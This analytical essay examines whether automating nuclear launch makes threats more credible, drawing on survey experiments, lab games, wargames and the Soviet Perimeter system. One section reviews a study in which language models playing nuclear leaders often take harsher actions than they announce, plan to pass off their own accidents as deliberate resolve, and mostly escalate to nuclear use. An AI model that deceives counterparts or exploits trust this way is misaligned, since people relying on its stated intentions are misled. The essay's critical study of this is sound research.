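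Horowitz suggests that this explains some differences between countries. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, during development of the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of Air Force Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew on board, especially for nuclear missions. Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. Horowitz expects that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will also find automation relatively tempting.

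Horowitz says nobody has enough evidence to test the argument. The examples also fit other explanations. He points out that autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers and may want machines that cannot disobey an order to launch. Such rulers could automate because they fear mutiny, even if no foreign enemy could destroy their arsenal.

If states automate because they lack confidence in their second-strike capability, a rival should treat automation first as a sign of fear. Jervis similarly argued that a state with a large arms budget may be an insecure one that will disarm if others conciliate it and arm further if they confront it. The rival may even have caused the fear, for example by building drones to track mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would make a disarming strike practical, because the launchers would keep moving while the attacker passed on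 their location, but their owner may not share his doubts. A rival that responds to the automation by building more drones will make the owner more afraid.

### The confident aggressor

Fear and aggression can go together. A conqueror makes enemies and has good reason to fear them. But an aggressor could also be unafraid and automate for leverage.

The fortifications that Germany planned for its western border are a partial precedent. Jervis cites Churchill's report of a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936. The minister said that once the forts were finished, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not enter Germany and would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies". The forts were purely defensive, but the German government expected them to help it dominate its neighbours.

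Another example with invented numbers illustrates how much this possibility should matter. Suppose that 30% of nuclear-armed states are expansionist, and that half of both the expansionist states and the others doubt their second-strike capability. States with such doubts automate with a probability of 0.2, and confident states with a probability of 0.02. In the third row of the table, confident expansionists automate for leverage with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02.

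| What the observer assumes | Chance that the state is insecure | Chance that it is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is known about automation | 50% | 30% |
| The state automates, and mainly insecure states do so | 91% | 30% |
| The state automates, and confident expansionists do so too | 73% | 44% |
| As above, but the state's arsenal is known to be secure | 0% | 81% |

If Horowitz's theory is complete, automation is strong evidence of fear and no evidence of expansionism. If confident aggressors may also automate, expansionism becomes more likely, but fear is still the better guess. The last row is the most useful because it shows that an observer should worry much more about the same system when the state that owns it has nothing to fear. An analyst should therefore assess how well the state's missiles would survive an attack before interpreting its automation.

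The confident aggressor may also be rare. An automatic red line is hard to move, which is inconvenient for a government that intends to keep expanding. It also exposes an otherwise safe state to accidents it could easily avoid. A government with a strong army on the conquered land might prefer to rely on that army.

### The assurance dilemma

Whatever the deployer's aims, its threat still depends on assuring the target that it won't be carried out if the target complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) builds on his 2024 article about what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more credible tend to make this assurance less credible. He thinks this helps explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. Estimates of how often American threats have succeeded range from 18% to 31%.

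Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may be planning an attack and using negotiations as cover. It may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. It may learn something from the target's concessions that leads it to ask for more. Or it may not control everyone who can inflict the punishment. In 1757 a French general agreed to let a defeated British garrison leave Fort William Henry in safety, but France's Native allies had not accepted the terms and attacked the column as it left.

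The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies the argument to the American oil embargo against Japan. Japanese diplomats offered concessions in the late summer and autumn of 1941, and President Roosevelt answered with new demands. Leaders in Tokyo concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly concedes that coercion theory can't fully explain that decision. He contrasts the embargo with the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Evidence from Russian archives suggests that Khrushchev was ready to accept this promise even without the secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey.

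A reliable machine could solve some of these problems. If it fires only when troops cross a certain line, it will not add a new demand after they stop, and it has no allies who might ignore the terms. A rival that knew the trigger condition could be more certain of its safety than if it had to rely on a foreign leader's mood. But this assurance covers only the machine, and its owner still has other weapons and can make other demands. Pauly calls for more research on how tying one's hands affects assurances as well as threats.

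Complying makes a rival less safe if the machine is prone to false alarms. Suppose again that a rival would gain 10 from an unpunished attack and lose 1,000 if the machine fired. If the chance of punishment is 5% after an attack and zero otherwise, attacking adds an expected loss of 50, which outweighs the expected gain of 9.5, so the rival holds back. Now suppose the machine has a 4.5% chance of firing during the crisis even if the rival does nothing. The threat is as credible as before, because the chance of punishment after an attack is still 5%, but it no longer deters the rival, because attacking now adds an expected loss of only 5.

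The rival might also make what Defense Priorities (2025) calls a "desperate grab for the gun". Against an automatic launch system, that would be a surprise attack on its sensors and communications, which its designers probably programmed it to respond to.

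## Experiments, laboratory games and wargames

Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is no historical case of a state using an automated launch system to coerce a rival. So to study how a rival would react, researchers have had to invent crises and observe how people, or more recently language models, act in them.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz set their survey experiments in a 2030 in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there.

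Some randomly chosen respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning network detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would have the final say. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that the automated system was on.

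Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures how credible they found the threat. They also said whether they would support British strikes alongside other NATO forces, which measures how well the threat works.

The second study dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third study used this softer wording with British Members of Parliament (MPs). Because few MPs took part, each read both versions of the threat, in random order.

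| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for striking | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

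In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported British strikes. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to NATO's promise to defend Estonia and to a suspicion that Putin was bluffing.

Automation therefore made the public see Russia as more resolved and less in control of its weapons. It did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted changes in all three, and suggest that opinions were already too extreme to shift much. That is likely, because Russia had just invaded a neighbour in the scenario, so respondents had strong evidence of its aims before they read about automation. Testing whether automation makes a state look aggressive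 would require a scenario in which its intentions were still in doubt.

The accident figure raises the earlier problem that false alarms make complying less safe. Suppose a respondent who reads the human version estimates a 40% chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes and a 20% chance if it holds back. Automation raises the first figure by about 12 points, to 52%, and the second by about 13, to 33%. Striking then adds 19 points of risk, compared with 20 in the human version, so a respondent who compared the two options would have no more reason to back down under automation.

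Yet opposition to striking rose in the first study. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to give way. That would make sense if giving way ended the crisis and Russia then switched the machine off, but Putin's threat includes no such promise. Respondents may simply have felt that the whole situation was more dangerous and reacted to that. If so, a state could gain from deploying automation even when it gives the rival no better reason to comply, at least until someone in the rival's government realizes this.

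### Why the politicians backed down

The MPs thought nuclear use was equally likely whether a person or a computer would decide, but they were less willing to cross the line if a computer would decide.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the computer, which is new and can't be reasoned with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown odds for their own sake, as many people do, because being unsure of a probability does not by itself change the expected harm. An MP who is certain that the chance is 39% should expect the same loss as one who thinks it could be anything from 9% to 69%, with an average of 39%.

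The other explanation is that automation gives MPs political cover to back down. Voters might forgive an MP for yielding to an unprecedented machine, but not to another of Putin's threats. If so, automation would work without making the threat more credible, and it would work best against governments that have to explain themselves to voters.

The evidence for any effect on MPs is fairly weak. Only one of three outcomes was significant (p ≈ 0.02), and the 117 participants had seen both versions and could guess what the researchers were comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves conclude from the unchanged credibility estimates that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

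A bigger limitation of all three samples is that respondents did not have to work out whether the system was on. Real governments would have to, and might never be sure. If a rival thought there was a one-in-five chance that the system was on, and would treat the threat as an ordinary one if it was off, the 12.3-point rise in credibility would shrink to about 2.5 points. Schwartz and Horowitz say they wanted to compare strong forms of both threats, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to later research.

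The two versions also differ in what triggers a response. The human threat concerns attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, while the computer will respond to any missile launch or aircraft deployment its sensors detect. This broader trigger may explain some of the extra fear of accidents. Russia is also unusual in having inherited a semi-automatic launch system from the Soviet Union and in having shown in Ukraine, by 2023, how much it was prepared to lose. An automated threat from a more cautious government might seem less believable.

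### Striking first out of fear

Survey respondents lose nothing if they misjudge Putin. In laboratory games, a player who misjudges an opponent loses earnings.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less in future and could no longer strike back, so deactivation was both a hostile act and a form of self-protection. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

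Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which fear was the only reason to attack. Neither player could profit from attacking, but a significant proportion of players attacked anyway, merely because the other player could. The rate of attack was the same whether or not the opponent belonged to the participant's own group, which had been formed on a trivial basis. *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis by Simunovic, points out that these players paid to protect what they had when they would have earned most by doing nothing. A later experiment with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that people attacked out of fear rather than spite.

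Even a small fear of attack can be enough to justify striking first. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker loses 1 point and the victim loses 10 and cannot strike back. A player should then strike if the chance that the other will strike is above 10%. Each player may also suspect that the other has worked this out, which raises both estimates.

The calculation changes if the victim has a device that retaliates automatically. If the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling it, striking carries an expected loss of 2 (the original 1, plus a 10% chance of losing 10), so the attacker should strike only if it puts the danger of waiting above 20%. If the chance of disabling the device is 50%, the threshold rises to 60%. If the attacker has no chance of disabling it, striking is always worse than waiting.

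By this reasoning, a retaliation system that rivals know about and can't destroy should calm a frightened opponent, while a vulnerable system prone to false alarms should frighten it more.

These experiments are most informative about how people judge each other's aims. The players feared malice when there was almost none, from people who had done nothing except have a button. Governments have more time and information than laboratory volunteers, and far more to lose by attacking, but they also have to interpret weapons that could destroy them.

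### Teams that automated because they felt vulnerable

Wargames put people in the position of the deployer and let researchers ask them why they chose to automate. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

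The researchers varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a time, and whether the team learned that the enemy had a similar weapon aimed at them. Each team faced one of these conditions, both, or neither.

Fear of losing their arsenal did not lead teams to use it early, contrary to a common theory about governments. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9% did in the second, and all of those teams had the cyberweapon. Among teams that had it, 21% of those safe from the enemy's cyberweapon used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, compared with 11% of those exposed to the enemy's. Among players whose team was exposed and had no cyberweapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own missiles would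 work.

Many teams, however, tried to cancel out the vulnerability by letting lower-ranking officers launch on their own authority, or by automating the launch. Some wanted the enemy to know. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would authorise its commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and tell the enemy so. A third would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had automatic authority to launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

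These plans fit Horowitz's argument that states automate out of fear for their arsenals, but Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams automated, or how many of those were vulnerable, so the strength of the connection is unknown. An observer would need those rates to infer fear from automation. The plans also show that fear can produce very different threats. A machine that launches when its owner is losing a conventional war is far more alarming than one that only retaliates for a nuclear attack.

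The game had no live opponent, so nobody had to interpret the announcements. The behavior of teams with cyberweapons gives some idea of how an opponent might have received them. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with a cyberweapon and no vulnerability used it, as did 92% of those with both. The briefing had warned that nobody knew how long the weapon's effects would last, in almost the same words that made vulnerable teams so cautious about their own arsenals. More than 30% of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway. Many players considered it one of the less escalatory options because it was covert.

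Those beliefs would be dangerous against an opponent with a dead hand. A system that treats lost contact with the leadership as a sign of decapitation may react to a cyberattack on communications as if the leaders were dead, while the attacker would think it had chosen a cautious option. Announcing the dead hand is supposed to prevent this, but players so confident in their cyberweapon might assume that the weapon would disable the dead hand too.

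There is still disagreement about how far cyber vulnerabilities drive governments towards or away from nuclear war. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes existing ideas on the subject as full of contradictory assumptions.

### A signal that the other side watched

In a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, players faced an opposing team in a future East Asian conflict where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the report on the game, players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve and commitment.

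The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves. In the game, Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China observed the exercise but took no other action.

The Chinese players' lack of reaction has several possible explanations. They may have noticed the setting and decided to be careful, or noticed it and not cared, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles threatens only those who fire them. Or the setting may have seemed insignificant to them compared with so many ships. A deployer that changes a software setting to show resolve faces the same difficulty, since it can't tell from a rival's silence whether the rival got the message.

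On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This confused the American players in turn, who saw no point in it and could not tell what China wanted. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. These moves may have seemed low-risk because nobody had died, but Japan and the United States considered them unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

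RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account suggests that misjudged intentions mattered at least as much. China's opponents couldn't work out the purpose of the AI's plan, and China underestimated how they would react to losing machines.

According to the foundation, RAND expects the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and the most when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But caution put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage, because China could choose when to escalate and they had to respond. After the missile attack they withdrew their fleets, and China declared victory.

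RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A crewed ship commits a government in a way that a drone does not, because the government would be under pressure to avenge any sailors killed. This suggests that automation could make a state look less resolved if it keeps people out of danger, even though a nuclear threat looks more credible when no human has to decide to carry it out. A single game can't settle the question, since the war might have gone differently with other players.

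### Crises between language models

Governments may also use AI to interpret a rival's signals. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding these signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence from 21 simulated nuclear crises between three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

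Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn it assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from verbal descriptions of 30 options. Payne scored the options on a scale that the models didn't see. Complete surrender scored −95, the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

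Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched word and deed on 72–75% of turns and Gemini on only 50%. Claude's honesty varied with how far it escalated:

| Score of Claude's action | Same as announced | Milder than announced | Harsher than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

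Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later, and says that Claude's opponents failed to adapt even though they had a record of its behaviour. The table makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is because it groups turns by what Claude did, and the most extreme actions are bound to include many that went beyond the announcement. An opponent instead needs to know how often a mild announcement comes before a harsh action.

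The paper is also unclear about how much warning an announcement could give. One appendix describes announcements as the only way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, each side saw the other's announcement only on the following turn. If the second description is correct, an announcement could not warn the opponent about the current move, and could only help it judge whether to believe later announcements.

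#### A reputation for holding back

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled mild actions and then took them. The other two models treated its restraint as predictable and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost every game against them. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time, mainly by escalating much further.

In one of these, GPT-5.2 announced a sharp escalation (350) on turn 18 but took only conventional action (80). On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and predicted that it would mobilise its conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a nuclear campaign (725).

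Payne describes GPT-5.2 as turning its reputation into a weapon, but the record of the last turn fits a simpler explanation at least as well: GPT-5.2 escalated because time was running out. It announced 725 and chose 725, so it did not lie. A rule that simulated accidents then raised the action to all-out nuclear war. The reasoning that Payne quotes is about striking military targets before the deadline and does not mention exploiting a reputation. Gemini wrongly assumed that an opponent that had held back for 18 turns would keep doing so when that meant certain defeat.

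A rival could make a similar mistake about an automated response. Years without a launch are good evidence of how a system behaves in peacetime, but not of what it would do in conditions it has never operated in.

#### Accidents and intentions

The accident rule is the part of the simulation that most closely resembles a weapon malfunction. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. The side responsible knew the escalation was an accident, but the other side saw only the result. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

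The models often planned to exploit their own accidents. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and decided to use this. Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent might see both as parts of one plan. The comments on accidents that Payne quotes in the main text all come from the side that had the accident. They show that a sender may expect a failure of control to be mistaken for resolve, but not how often the other side made that mistake.

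GPT-5.2 made the opposite misreading when Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced. It raised the possibility that Claude "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne thinks that Claude was doing this on purpose, and that GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto an opponent that didn't share it. But the suspicion was not foolish, because the simulation had so many accidents and GPT-5.2 had no way to distinguish a reckless opponent from an unlucky one.

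A state explaining an accident would face the same problem, because its apology would be cheap talk. Some of the models also quickly identified the advantage of staying silent.

#### Did the threats work?

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved using nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, whereas 9% of the human teams in the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used them.

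The two figures are not directly comparable. The human teams wrote a single plan for each scenario and never faced a reply. Payne's models played for many turns under rules that favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the harsher action gained territory in proportion to how much harsher its action was. A model that backed down automatically lost territory, and losing enough ended the game. The low rate of de-escalation may therefore reflect the scoring as much as how the models interpret threats.

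Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up escalation. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other credible, but one used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, but that game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Credibility seems to have strengthened the effect of what each side expected the other to do, since a believable threat to escalate is more alarming than a believable habit of restraint. Whether an automated response that is certain to fire alarms a rival could therefore depend on what the rival thinks will trigger it.

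Payne warns against statistical confidence in the findings because the study included only 21 games. Payne also expected newer models to replace the three tested soon, and they have. The comparison between games with and without deadlines is the most useful guide for anyone testing the newer models, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to an evaluator who tried only games without deadlines.

### What each design can show about an adversary's inferences

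The Estonia experiments are the only ones here that isolate automation as a cause. Participants were randomly assigned a threat to read, so the rise in perceived resolve must come from the wording, though the wording changed the trigger as well as the decision-maker. In the first-strike games, researchers can observe what people do when they fear an attack, but have to infer what the players believed from their choices. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* shows why a frightened team might automate, but not how its rival would respond. RAND's game included a rival who could respond, but it produced only one sequence of events.

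Unlike the studies of people, Payne's simulation had each model write down a prediction of what its opponent would do, which Payne could compare with what happened. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. When the models underestimated an opponent, they missed by well over 100 points. The average error can therefore understate the errors that matter most, which are those that leave a side unprepared for an attack.

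The same method would work with people. One team could secretly decide whether to switch on an automated response and choose its trigger. The other would receive an intelligence report with a known error rate, as the followers did in Huck and Müller's experiment, and estimate the first team's resolve, aims and control before choosing what to do. Researchers could measure how far each estimate was from the truth. They could also vary the error rate to see how high it must be before the 12-point gain in credibility disappears, and whether the fear of accidents disappears with it.

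## Perimeter: a retaliation system kept secret

The automated launch systems in these experiments and games were imaginary. The nearest real equivalent is Perimeter, a Soviet system for delivering an order to retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. According to *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026), an article in the Russian history magazine Родина, the Soviet government ordered the system's development on 30 August 1974 and put it on combat duty in January 1985. Moscow did not tell its rivals, and the public learned of the system from an American newspaper article in 1993.

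### How the launch order gets out

Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, corrects a common error about the name "Dead Hand." In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), he explains that the Dead Hand is a general approach to nuclear command that the Soviet Union developed and Russia apparently still uses. Perimeter is only one of many communication systems that serve it.

Since the early 1970s, the main plan has been ride-out, meaning that the country waits until an attack has landed before it retaliates. The sequence runs as follows:

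1. The early-warning system reports a missile attack, and the national leadership issues a *preliminary command*. This launches nothing, but it allows command posts to transmit a launch order later.
2. The command posts wait for the launch order from the central command post.
3. If no order comes, officers in a reserve command post check whether they have lost contact with the leadership and whether nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory.
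4. If both are true, the officers can issue the launch order themselves.
5. The order goes out through several channels. One is Perimeter, whose command missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the order as they fly over the country.
6. Surviving missiles in silos receive the order and launch automatically, without any action by their crews. Later versions of Perimeter can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

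People must therefore act twice, once to issue the preliminary command and once to issue the launch order, which makes the system semi-automatic.

The reserve posts also have no permission to act if the leaders die before issuing the preliminary command, so someone at the top still has to react in the few minutes between the first warning and the first explosion. An attacker whose warheads reached Moscow without triggering the early-warning system might therefore prevent retaliation, though Russia may have other arrangements for that case.

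### How automatic was it?

People who worked on the system have given conflicting accounts of it. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair made it public in the *New York Times* in October 1993, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a machine that needed very little human help. The General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message, containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, to a radio station near Moscow. Electronic devices there would detect a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby, then assemble the launch order and transmit it. A small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

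One of Blair's sources was Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had helped to perfect Perimeter. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision (Khodorkovsky, 2026, *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*).

Other Soviet officials disagreed about whether an automatic trigger ever entered service. A Pentagon contractor interviewed a number of them around the end of the Cold War, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Colonel-General Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored systems in which sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation or air pressure would launch the command missiles, but had judged them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work. Several others said that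 the automatic trigger did enter service, for use only in crises.

Some of the people who disagreed about whether the system was automatic may have been describing the same equipment. If leaders switch the system on, sensors detect the explosions, and an officer turns a key in response to a signal on a panel, one engineer might call the system automatic and another might not. But Danilevich was talking about a design that the Soviet Union had dropped, so this can't explain all of the disagreement.

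Engineers also considered a timer that would have launched the command missiles unless somebody sent an order to stop within a set period after leaders activated Perimeter. They abandoned the idea because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), which cites Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces.

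### A test that looked ordinary

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested the whole chain. The General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet intercontinental missiles. The SS-18 then launched from its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

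American intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the launches seemed to be an unremarkable test. The Soviet Union tested missiles often, and an analyst would have seen nothing unusual without suspecting that the rocket had sent the launch command to the SS-18.

The 1984 test was one of Jervis's indices, but American analysts lacked the theory to interpret it. The test was excellent evidence that Soviet forces could retaliate without their leaders, but the United States didn't draw that conclusion, even though it had the flight data. In Bayesian terms, the Americans thought two launches in an hour were about as likely from a state without a Dead Hand as from a state with one. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, George Shultz, the secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, never heard about it while in office.

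The secrecy also hid evidence about Soviet aims. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the contractor's study found that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness, while virtually all of the Soviet interviewees had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. A system built to survive a strike on the Soviet leadership would have been a sign of that fear, but Washington might not have read it that way. An official who already thought Moscow planned to fight and win a nuclear war could have seen Perimeter as part of that plan.

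### Why the Soviet Union said nothing

David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, recalled in an obituary in West Hawaii Today that Yarynich had called the system's secrecy "utter stupidity", because the system could deter an adversary only if the adversary knew about it. In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously shared details with Blair, and in 2003 he published a book on nuclear command with the American organisation where Blair worked. He hoped that Russia and the United States would eventually share their command secrets, which he believed would let them deter each other with far fewer warheads.

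His argument is right about any deterrence that depends on Perimeter itself, but it is less clear how much the Soviet Union lost by keeping it secret. Even without knowing about Perimeter, American leaders could have doubted that a strike on Moscow would prevent retaliation, since the United States had backup arrangements of its own. It kept an airborne command post in flight during the Cold War, and Blair reported that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. An attacker who assumed that Soviet generals had similar instructions would already have had a strong reason to hold back. The secrecy would have mattered most if an American president had come to believe during a crisis that decapitation would work.

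In a 2009 interview carried by KPBS, Thompson offered three explanations for the secrecy. The Soviet government was extremely secretive and did not tell even its own arms negotiators about the system. Publicity would also have made it easier for the United States to disable, deceive or destroy it. Finally, Thompson argued that its builders meant it to restrain their own leaders rather than to serve as a classic deterrent. Without it, those leaders might feel that they had only ten minutes to retaliate after a radar warning that could turn out to be a flock of geese.

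This last idea makes sense as an explanation of how Perimeter could reduce the danger of war. Suppose a Soviet leader counts the loss of any chance to retaliate as 100 units of harm, and starting a war over a false alarm as 1,000. With no backup, he should launch once he is more than about 91% sure the alarm is real. If Perimeter gives a 90% chance of retaliation even after his death, the expected harm from waiting during a real attack falls to 10 units, so he should wait until he is about 99% sure. He has to trust the system for this to work, but the Americans don't have to know about it.

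The theory that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders explains the secrecy less well. The system would have calmed them just as well if the Americans had known about it, so the theory explains why secrecy might have done little harm, but not why anyone chose it. People who spent their careers on a doomsday system also have a reason to remember it as a safety device, and the interview contains no document from the 1970s or 1980s that states this purpose. Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer overall.

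If the Soviets deliberately chose to keep Perimeter secret, the best explanation is that they feared sabotage. Players in the wargame *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were quick to attack an enemy's nuclear command network when they had a weapon that could do it. But a government can announce that a backup exists without revealing its frequencies or the location of its antennas. The United States did something like this with its airborne command post, which Thompson says it told the Soviets about to deter them. Habit probably explains much of the Soviet secrecy.

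### The proposal to tell the enemy

At least one senior Soviet official wanted to tell the adversary about a different version of the system. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department responsible for the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike system. The top leadership would activate the system in a crisis, and Belyakov added in parentheses, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the passage in 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

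Podvig compared this to Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. Belyakov had evidently understood that such a system cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists.

His complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not running a fully automatic system in 1985. It also shows that the proposal was for a temporary crisis measure. Belyakov did not explain in that passage what the notification would say, how the United States could check it, or whether the leadership would announce that it had switched the system off again.

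Podvig writes that leaders would "presumably" have switched to automatic mode by issuing the preliminary command at the start of the crisis and informed the adversary that they had done so. The table compares this with normal operation.

| Step | Normal operation | Automatic mode, as Podvig presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary command | Leaders issue it after detecting a missile attack | Leaders issue it when a crisis begins and tell the adversary |
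| Confirmation of an attack | Officers rely on sensors and lost communications | Sensors confirm the attack |
| Launch order | Officers in a command post issue it | Equipment issues it with no further human input |
| Delivery | Command missiles and other channels | The same |

If he is right, the change would close the gap in the normal sequence, because leaders who died without warning would already have given permission. It would also remove a safeguard. Normally, a false sensor reading in peacetime cannot start anything, because the preliminary command has not been given.

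Washington would have had trouble interpreting the notification. It would have learned of the system in the middle of a crisis, with no way to inspect it and, as far as it knew, without ever having seen it work. It could have taken the message as a bluff. It might also have picked up the preliminary command. If it knew that Soviet leaders normally issued this command only after detecting an attack, it might have concluded that they thought war had begun. An announcement years earlier, in a quiet period, would have given American analysts time to understand the system and Soviet officials time to answer questions.

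Podvig has described the automatic capability differently over time. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine, and that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the capability to work in automatic mode already existed in the 1980s. The accounts differ partly because the earlier comments were about Perimeter as a communications channel, while the later ones were about the command system around it. They are still not fully compatible, since Belyakov was asking for something that the government had yet to create. Podvig has consistently said, more narrowly, that no known document shows the Soviet system operating automatically.

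### Medvedev's remark

By 2025 the Dead Hand was famous enough for a politician to use it as a taunt. In late July, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, was trading insults online with President Trump over the war in Ukraine. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, which he sarcastically called non-existent.

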